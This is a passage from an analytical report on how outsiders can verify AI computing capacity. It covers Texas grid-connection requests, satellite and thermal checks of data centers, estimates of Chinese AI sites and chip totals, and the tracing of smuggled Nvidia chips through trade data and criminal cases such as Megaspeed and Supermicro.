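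Satellite images could show that work had stopped, but not why or how long the stoppage would last. In early 2025, either removing the second phase from a forecast or keeping its original schedule would have been wrong in the long run. The first phase continued in the meantime, so the data center as a whole was never paused.

### Phantom requests for electricity

Requests for grid connections produce the most inflated totals. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had 63 GW of requests from large electricity users at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT (2026) told the state senate that the total had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, with data centers making up around 90%. By comparison, the highest demand recorded in Texas is about 85 GW.

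Part of the reason is that developers pursue several sites at once to see which can get permits and power first. If a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies in three places, it adds 1.5 GW to the total. Other requests come from speculators who may have neither a customer nor the money to build. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT had received no technical studies for more than 300 GW of the requests, and often had only minimal information about those projects.

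ERCOT sorts the requests by how far they have progressed. The next table starts with the April 2026 figures in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* and removes the least advanced group at each step to show how the total shrinks.

| Requests that remain | Power (GW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All requests up to 2033 | 445.8 | 100% |
| Studies submitted | 124.8 | 28% |
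| Study requirements met | 31.1 | 7% |
| Approved to switch on | 9.1 | 2% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

If all the requests were for AI data centers with a peak PUE of 1.4 and 1,000 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the full list would represent about 320 million H100e, and the part in operation about 4 million. The real figure for AI is lower, because large users also include cryptocurrency mines and factories.

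The table shows that very little of the total existed in April 2026. The 1.3% is not a success rate, because many of the projects are not due for years and some that had no studies in April will eventually open. The last row also uses a different measure from the others. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines that measure as the highest consumption observed at each site, which may be well below what the site could use.

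Knuhtsen and colleagues put "phantom" data center demand in Texas at 311 GW. That is close to the amount of demand for which ERCOT had no studies, so it is probably better read as an estimate of unproven demand than as a count of duplicate requests. ERCOT's categories do not separate the two. Some utilities have started to ask applicants for this information. AEP Texas requires them to disclose overlapping requests, prove they control the site and show they can pay.

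In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to verify data center projects before letting them advance, and ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 of them (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT aimed to file its findings by 10 December, according to Utility Dive. The results should show more clearly how many projects have land, owners and a plan for power, though the survey relies on developers' answers.

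### Is a finished data center running?

A completed building can still be waiting for cooling equipment, electricity or chips. The developer of a Nebius data center in New Jersey promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. That September, Knuhtsen and colleagues found enough chillers on the roof for only 25 MW, and workers were still installing the second batch in mid-December. They estimated that about 25 MW was running.

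Counting chillers gives a rough upper limit on how much a data center can run, and thermal images can help show how much is running. Chillers and transformers warm up under load, so working equipment emits more infrared radiation than similar equipment that is switched off.

SatVu (2025) says its thermal image of the Bitcoin mine in Rockdale shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. With repeated images, analysts could watch a new phase start up. But SatVu sells these images, and its announcement includes no comparison with the mine's electricity records. A single image also captures only one moment, so equipment that looks cold may just be off that day.

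The best independent evidence comes from aircraft and drones, such as the thermal photographs of the turbines at Colossus. Those turbines were simple to check because they stood in the open. Measuring how hard the computers inside are working is more difficult, because weather and the type of cooling affect how warm the equipment looks. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) says the company flies one or two thermal drone missions a week to check sites, but a foreign government would seldom allow such flights over its territory.

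Analysts also can't identify the type of computing from heat alone, because Bitcoin mines and AI data centers both convert electricity into heat. Thermal images would be most useful for checking whether a known AI site is idle, a question that also arises with unused data centers in China.

### False leads and missing sites

Inflated announcements would create a lot of unnecessary work for states monitoring an AI agreement. At $1,000 per high-resolution image, photographing each of Sightline's 777 projects once would cost $777,000, and many of the images would show empty land. Even if analysts started with free images, they would have to find the right plot for each project and check the empty ones again later, since a stalled project can restart.

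The more serious risk is that a government believes its rival's announcements. If it counted all 16 GW that Sightline listed for 2026 when only 5 GW was under construction, it would expect about three times as much new capacity as visible construction supported. It might then speed up its own projects or refuse limits. But a government that dismissed every ambitious schedule as publicity would have been surprised by xAI.

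An agreement could reduce the confusion by requiring states to declare a site when it reaches a physical milestone, such as the start of land clearing, and to report each later stage. Other states could check much of this with overhead imagery. But the deadline for declaring a site would have to be short enough to catch a project built as fast as Colossus 1.

Checking announcements can remove unbuilt projects from a list, but it cannot reveal a site that a state has hidden. Counting an unbuilt project and missing a hidden one could also cancel out in a national total. If a state announced a 1 GW campus, never built it, and secretly built another of the same size elsewhere, the total would be correct, but inspectors would be watching the wrong site.

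## How much can outsiders establish about data centers in China?

China is the closest available test of how open-source methods would work against a rival state. Its records are harder for foreigners to use than American ones, and its government treats AI as a strategic technology. But it's an easier case than a state cheating on an agreement, because no agreement yet gives Chinese owners a reason to hide their chips from inspectors. Outsiders have made useful estimates of a few large Chinese sites and a rough estimate of the country's total supply of AI chips, but they can't locate most of those chips.

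### Three sites out of 86

According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September 2026 were Chinese. *The Build-out* attributes the low number to the limits of open-source verification. Epoch AI has since expanded the database to 99 sites. Its November study of China names three large AI sites: Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu, and the data center company VNET's site at Ulanqab.

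Outsiders know roughly where to look for China's data centers. Under its "East Data, West Compute" policy, the government designated eight data center hubs and wanted 60% of new computing capacity built in them, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) by Strider, an intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used public sources to map the largest clusters and found them in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have more wind and solar power than they can use. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* covers several data center districts in more detail, including the substations and power plants that supply them.

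Outsiders have a harder time establishing what is inside a particular building. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance, the largest tenant, is a private company, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most primary sources are in Chinese. VNET and the only other Chinese data center landlord listed in the United States have together won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since 2024, so most of that business has gone to companies that foreign investors know less about.

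Permits and local opposition revealed a lot about xAI's turbines in Memphis, but they are less help in China. Everlyn and colleagues say construction there is largely free of public protests. Epoch AI's timeline for the VNET campus relies on satellite images, Epoch's cooling model and information about chips. Substations are often indoors, where satellite images can't show the equipment.

The cooling equipment can also differ from what analysts are used to seeing at American sites. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe a campus in Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 MW, that has no central chiller plant. They say this design is common in the region. Analysts could not estimate the heat such a campus gives off by counting chillers.

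Some leads come from people instead of images. TechNode (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images could confirm the construction but not the chip order.

### What the images showed at Horinger

Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers the Huawei campus in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot. Cottier and Bye (2026) say in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Epoch AI searched the major Chinese hubs broadly, then reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth. The Horinger project was public knowledge, and land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

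The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Since this was too little for AI servers, Cottier and Bye applied the cooling model only to the four apparently complete buildings in the West and South zones. The model gave a total of 286 MW of IT power for those four buildings.

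The next table shows how Epoch AI dates each building. The power and computing figures show how much each building adds to the campus total when it opens.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Jun 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | Moving fans, later water vapour above the cooling towers |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | Moving fans, parked cars |
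| 5 (South) | Aug 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | Moving fans |
| 2 (West) | Dec 2026, projected | 46 | 23,000 | Local government notice of completion |
| 6 (South) | Feb 2028, projected | 135 | 37,000 | Under construction; reported chip capacity |

The three operating buildings total 170 MW. This is lower than their cooling capacity suggests because Epoch AI multiplied its estimate by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Huawei's buildings may not match that average. If they were full, their estimated computing capacity would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

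### How Epoch AI inferred the chips

No image shows which chips Huawei installed. Company documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large AI models. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the first building has a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that the others have only the newer 910C.

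The result for the three operating buildings was about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips. Huawei's disclosures suggest that one 910C equals about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for roughly 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e.

As a check, Cottier and Bye compared this with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received about 11% of them. That share is plausible for the company's flagship site, but the comparison only shows that enough chips existed.

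Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The upper bound is almost four times the lower, and a treaty limit of 100,000 H100e would fall between them.

The comparison with the United States is much more certain. At 81,000 H100e, Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then put at 1.112 million. Even the top of the interval would be 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5%.

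Much of the difference comes from the chips:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | about 560 |
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about 1,180 |

An analyst who assumed that Horinger had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100e, above the top of the confidence interval. Assuming Huawei chips is fairly safe at Huawei's own campus. The assumption is weaker at Ulanqab, where Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) also assumes 910Cs but calls ByteDance's ownership of them "speculative". If ByteDance had installed Nvidia's latest chips there, the campus could have more than twice the estimated capacity and look the same from above.

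### What does "more than 250 AI data centers" include?

Three sites seem very few next to the figure of more than 250 Chinese AI data centers in Strider and SCSP's report. That figure is for mid-2024 and comes from a senior analyst at a research institute affiliated with China's industry ministry. The report's summary says that China had built these data centers or announced plans to build them, but a later passage says that construction had at least begun on all of them. The difference matters because China has so many unbuilt projects. In Inner Mongolia, operating projects account for only 7.46% of planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026).

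Strider searched for facilities that Chinese sources describe as "intelligence computing" or "supercomputing" centers and that authoritative sources link to machine learning or similar work. It found 207, of which 106 were at least partly operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 are abroad, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig, in the Philippines. Eight of the operating sites opened between 2010 and 2016, before large language models existed, and some of the 207 are probably scientific supercomputers that do a little AI work.

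The count is also a poor measure of size. Strider found capacity figures for 94 of the operating sites, totalling more than 350 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). If the figures are for 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half its 8-bit speed, the total is about 354,000 H100e. The average site would then have about 3,800 H100e, and Horinger would be 21 times as large. Even this total is rough, because Strider often couldn't tell which number format a figure referred to and used the maximum planned capacity for projects built in phases.

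Strider and SCSP conclude that China will exceed its official 2025 targets, based on a larger total of 750 exaFLOPS. But more than half of that capacity was at sites that weren't operating, and they expect many unfinished sites to take another five to ten years to reach full capacity. It is therefore fairer to compare the targets with capacity at the operating sites.

### Are the halls empty?

If many Chinese data centers stand empty, a count of buildings overstates the country's computing capacity. Everlyn and colleagues say that vacancy is high even though China is short of AI capacity. They attribute this to the industry originally building for many small customers and ending up with too many halls of that kind. A vacancy rate for all data centers is therefore weak evidence of whether AI chips are idle. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* similarly reports that many sites in the western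 regions still do general-purpose computing and storage.

Tan and colleagues dispute the common view that Inner Mongolia's data centers are mostly empty. The campus they visited was being built to order for two internet companies, and the surrounding zone had 22 data center projects, according to a local report. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data about the Chinese market, and one busy campus doesn't establish how full the others are. The 76% occupancy in the Horinger New Area suggests that data centers there are neither mostly empty nor completely full.

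Empty halls would also make an agreement harder to verify, because an owner who already has a building with power and cooling only needs to install the servers. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months at Horinger. Analysts watching for new construction would miss the installation, so they would need to detect chip deliveries or the cooling equipment starting up.

### Estimating China's total supply

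Outsiders can also count chips instead of buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled or made and the chips abroad that Chinese companies can use over the internet. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing capacity | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
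|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the most certain part because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. These purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with reduced computing speed. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), although ChinaTalk says the H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

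Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic capacity. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 Huawei 910C chips, while Epoch AI later estimated 907,000. Using Epoch AI's figure would add about 200,000 H100e.

Remote access is the largest component of ChinaTalk's estimate and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk assumed a range of sizes for known clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. A simulation combined these assumptions, so the result depends heavily on the size of the multiplier.

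The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the low and high ends in the table. This makes the range too wide if the errors are independent. But ChinaTalk is less confident in its method than the range implies, and says only that the total is correct to within an order of magnitude.

A companion article estimated how much computing China's AI models need and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors worked separately, so the match makes the figure somewhat more credible, though estimates this uncertain could easily agree by chance.

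Official statistics offer another rough check. Trivium China reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOPS of AI computing in May 2026, about 17% of the national total. That implies about 1,630 exaFLOPS nationally, or 1.65 million H100e if the figures are for 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's three components inside China add up to a similar total, 1.8 million. That is 9% of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses as the world total, which is close to the share in Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China.

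### How much can be tied to a place?

Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Ulanqab total 204,000 H100e, or about 11% of the estimated 1.8 million inside China. Cottier and Bye think Wuhu probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger. Adding 81,000 for Wuhu would raise the share to about 16%, still far below the 44% of global capacity that Epoch AI estimated its database covered in September 2026. The true share for China is probably lower, because the 1.8 million estimate is older than the site estimates and China has acquired more chips since.

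Strider's operating sites would add up to 354,000 H100e and bring the located share to roughly 30%. The first AI buildings at Horinger and Ulanqab opened after Strider's cutoff, so there should be little double counting. But Strider took its capacity figures from public announcements and lacked addresses for some sites.

The SemiAnalysis model covers far more buildings, with over 1,000 data centers and 24 GW of capacity, but it does not yet separate out AI capacity. At the average ratio of IT power to computing capacity for Horinger and Ulanqab, 1.8 million H100 equivalents would need only about 3.5 GW, so most of the mapped capacity is probably not used for AI. A foreign government with the full map would still have to work out which buildings had the AI chips.

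Chips that Chinese companies use abroad may be easier to locate than those in China. The largest cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate of this remote access is one that Oracle and ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia, and Epoch AI already tracks a large data center in Johor Bahru. But locating a building does not show how much of it a Chinese company rents. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

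### A conjecture about a military complex in Beijing

All the data centers located so far are commercial or openly sponsored by local governments. Military computing is much harder to assess. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a military command center on a site of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing. The newspaper based its report on satellite images and information from American officials, and the experts it consulted thought the deep excavations would become bunkers for military leaders.

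Such a complex could also house a large AI cluster, but this is conjecture. The site's reported purpose is command and protection, and its size is not evidence of AI chips. A command center would have computers, cooling and backup power anyway, so seeing some of that equipment would not show whether the site houses an AI cluster.

Whether open sources could rule out a cluster depends on its size. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW of IT power, more than Horinger's three operating buildings have now. Machinery on the scale of Horinger's would be a strong reason to investigate, and its absence from clear images of the finished site would make such a large cluster less likely. But 5,000 H100e would need only about 10 MW, which a headquarters of that size might use for ordinary purposes. Open sources can neither confirm nor rule out a cluster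 that small, and there are no press releases, investor reports or tenants to provide more evidence.

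## How are smuggled AI chips traced?

Analysts who know a Chinese data center's power still need to know which chips its owner could get. Some of the fastest chips in China were smuggled into the country. Investigators trace these chips mainly by comparing two records of the same goods, such as the exporter's and the importer's. Most of their findings are leads or allegations that no court has tested.

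The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia then sold China the slower H20, which complied. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. In December 2025 the US government said it would allow sales of a faster chip, the H200, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by BISI, a British research institute. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued new licensing requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records.

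Because export rules keep changing, an investigator has to know a chip's model and export date to tell whether anyone broke the law. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so sellers there can advertise them, and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

### Comparing trade statistics

The exporting and importing countries usually both record a shipment, and mirror trade statistics compare the two records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is about $3.2 billion.

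Smuggling could produce such a gap, because a smuggler has a reason to mislabel restricted servers when they leave Malaysia but not when they enter China. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, they intercepted servers worth $12.2 million declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for another Asian destination. These seizures show that mislabeling happens, but the October shipment equals only 0.4% of the gap.

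The statistics do not show what was inside the servers. Customs authorities classify goods with an international system of six-digit codes. Countries can add their own digits, but comparisons between two countries normally have to use only the first six. A server with eight restricted GPUs has the same six-digit code as one with none.

Prices can help trace smuggled chips. The units seized in Kuala Lumpur were worth about S$232,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. If China's import records show a similar average price, the goods were probably AI servers, though they could have contained H20s, which were legal for much of the period.

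The gap may also have innocent causes. Import figures normally include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, but this usually adds only a few per cent. Trade through a third place can add much more. China generally records imports by the country that made the goods, while Malaysia records exports by the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to a Hong Kong distributor that sells them on to the mainland, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally pushed American import figures above China's export figures.

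Malaysia makes servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). By the end of 2024, Supermicro was shipping from new production lines there, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month. At an illustrative $100,000 per rack, those lines alone could produce $6 billion of equipment a year, so lawful sales of a modest share of it to China could account for the gap.

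Chinese companies also bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. If a little under a fifth of that had arrived in Malaysian-made servers through a third country, it would account for the whole $3.2 billion.

The gap is therefore consistent with smuggling. Its size makes large-scale smuggling more likely, but lawful trade could explain some or all of it. A useful next step would be to check whether Malaysia recorded an extra $3 billion of server exports to places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. If it did, indirect trade would be a much better explanation than false labels.

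Epoch AI published the comparison on 17 September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers. Trade data can give an earlier hint. In 2025 Lennart Heim noticed that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had reached $1.87 billion in March, Tom's Hardware reported. That was more than four times the figure for March 2024 and about 550 times the figure for March 2023. The surge might have meant that Malaysia was becoming a route to China, or simply that companies were equipping new data centers there.

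Under an AI agreement, mirror statistics would work only as long as the suspected importer published honest figures. A government secretly buying chips could withhold the figures, although a sudden gap would attract attention.

### Following shipments and purchases

Unlike national trade statistics, which combine thousands of shipments, customs and shipping records can show individual ones, often with the names of the seller and buyer. C4ADS (2026) used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

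C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutes. It found that they had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

These sums total $15.1 million, or about 0.5% of the Malaysian trade gap. The institutions' chips were worth about $30,000 each. At that price, an average shipment of $268,000 would hold about nine chips, or roughly one standard eight-GPU server. By comparison, the largest alleged smuggling scheme involved about 80,000 chips.

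C4ADS's method explains much of the difference. It counted a chip only when a document explicitly mentioned it, and its search of government records covered about six months. Detailed shipment records are sold for only some countries. A search for Nvidia model names would miss any server declared as "computer components". C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

An earlier search of trade records found even less. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, traced six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies.

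These records are useful because they name a buyer, a date and a chip model, which officials and journalists can check. In November 2026, for example, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on purchases by universities that the United States had blacklisted. Advertisements are weaker evidence, because a seller may not have the goods. WireScreen found several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one said its chips came from Malaysia.

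Researchers have also found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces suggest that the developers used these chips, but don't show where the chips were. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centers abroad, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI reviewed them in April 2026. A trace in a model is therefore much weaker evidence of smuggling than a server in a Chinese university.

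### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Another way to find missing chips is to compare how many a company has imported with how many it can show. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company founded in 2023. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

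A chip that is missing from a count has not necessarily gone to China. Some of the 50,000 may have been in storage or on the way to a data center, or may have arrived after Nvidia's count. Megaspeed may also have sold some lawfully. When Epoch AI modelled the case in April 2026, it allowed for the possibility that the company had diverted none at all. (Diversion is the movement of chips out of the lawful supply chain towards a buyer barred from receiving them.)

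Later evidence made the innocent explanations less convincing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centers, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Megaspeed had reportedly also bought from a server maker, Aivres, so Nvidia's refusal to sell would not necessarily have cut off its supply.

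Ownership records add less evidence than the stock count. C4ADS traced a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which would be a reason to look closely at a company but is not evidence that it broke the law. Intelligence agencies may have information that company registers would not contain. For example, the *New York Times* cited US intelligence sources as saying that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

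In November 2026 US authorities confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors made public an indictment alleging that three men had diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, its customers and others. Oreskovic says this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling.

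Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the US government. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

The Megaspeed count comes closest so far to a public test of tracking chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart recommend for an AI agreement. It needed only import data and the seller's site visits to reveal a gap of tens of thousands of chips, but it could not show where those chips had gone.

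### What prosecutors allege about Supermicro

The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three men over $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked there, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men sold the servers to a pass-through company, which had them sent on to China.

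The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sent to the pass-through company. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the company could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that brokers sent most of the servers to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted.

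The indictment of 8 December replaces the earlier one and links the case to Megaspeed. It adds a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, to Liaw and Chang (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors say Shao, a Chinese national, financed the purchases and coordinated shipments. They also allege that Liaw had a broker arrange for more than 1,000 servers to go to Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI had concluded that Megaspeed and the pass-through company appeared to be different businesses. They may be, but adding the two cases' totals now risks counting some servers twice.

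Very little of this has been tested in court, and no jury has yet considered either the $2.5 billion or the $510 million figure. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first but signed a plea agreement in September, Farrell reports. The agreement is strong evidence about Sun's own part in the scheme, but it does not prove the case against the others or establish the total value of the servers.

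The quantities backed by stronger evidence are much smaller. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global supports a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 2% of the 80,000 chips Epoch AI estimates for the Supermicro case. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025. BISI puts one of them, also from March 2026, at $170 million. Other countries have brought cases too. Singapore's police arrested three men in February 2025 over server sales, according to the research institute Pacific Forum.

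Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that US inspectors were shown replica servers after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The allegation matters for any agreement that relies on inspections because, if true, counting machines in a warehouse was not enough. The inspectors would have had to confirm that the machines worked and contained the right chips.

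Even careful inspectors can only confirm where chips are on the day they visit, and the chips can be moved afterwards. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips, which was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

### Nvidia's change of position

For years Nvidia disputed that smuggling was a significant problem. In 2025 Tom's Hardware quoted the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR, he had not publicly acknowledged the smuggling before.

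In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips there. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he maintained the company had complied with export controls.

In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom prosecutors have not charged.

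The testimony makes it hard to argue that smuggling is a myth, because it went against Nvidia's interests and earlier statements. But Huang gave no estimate of how many chips had gone to China, and he said Nvidia was learning about companies that Megaspeed may have worked with "through media reports, just as you are". He attributed the leaks to buyers several steps removed from Nvidia, whom the company could not easily control.

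A manufacturer could in principle know much more. Huang said Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, and had created two senior posts for compliance and intelligence. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. If chips reliably reported their location, investigators would not have to reconstruct it from customs forms. So far, however, almost all the public evidence has come from older methods.

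### Who noticed first?

The next table shows who appears to have noticed each scheme first and how long it had run before the public learned of it. Who noticed first is uncertain in some cases because governments seldom say when an investigation began.

| Scheme | Who noticed first | How long it had run when it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | US government, apparently | More than a year (2024 to March 2026) | Officials put a hold on shipments; prosecutors later brought charges |
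| Megaspeed | US government, by 2024 | About two years after the first imports | Reporters compared imports with Nvidia's count |
| Sales in China while the US restricted the H20 | Journalists | About 3 months (April to July 2025) | *Financial Times* investigation |
| Six shipments through Vietnam and Malaysia | Researchers | About 10 months after the earliest known date, July 2024 | Trade records |
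| 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Researchers | Up to about 44 months (2023 to September 2026) | Trade records |
| University purchases | Researchers | About 14 months (July 2025 to September 2026) | Chinese government records |
| Malaysia–China trade gap | Researchers | About 32 months (January 2024 to September 2026) | Mirror trade statistics |
| Two shipments seized in Malaysia, 2026 | Customs officers | Unknown | Seizure before re-export |

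The government seems to have been the first to notice suspected smuggling in the two largest cases. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, well before reporters published the stock gap. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes a long delay between the hold on shipments and the indictment. During that time, outsiders could not tell that officials had noticed anything. Nvidia also had doubts about Megaspeed by June 2025 but did not discuss them publicly until the hearing. No manufacturer was the first to alert the public in any of these cases.

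Journalists were the fastest to publish. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China since April. It repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as an assembler of popular black-market servers, eight months before prosecutors charged the company's co-founder. Some of those servers may also appear in the indictment, though Epoch AI could not establish how many.

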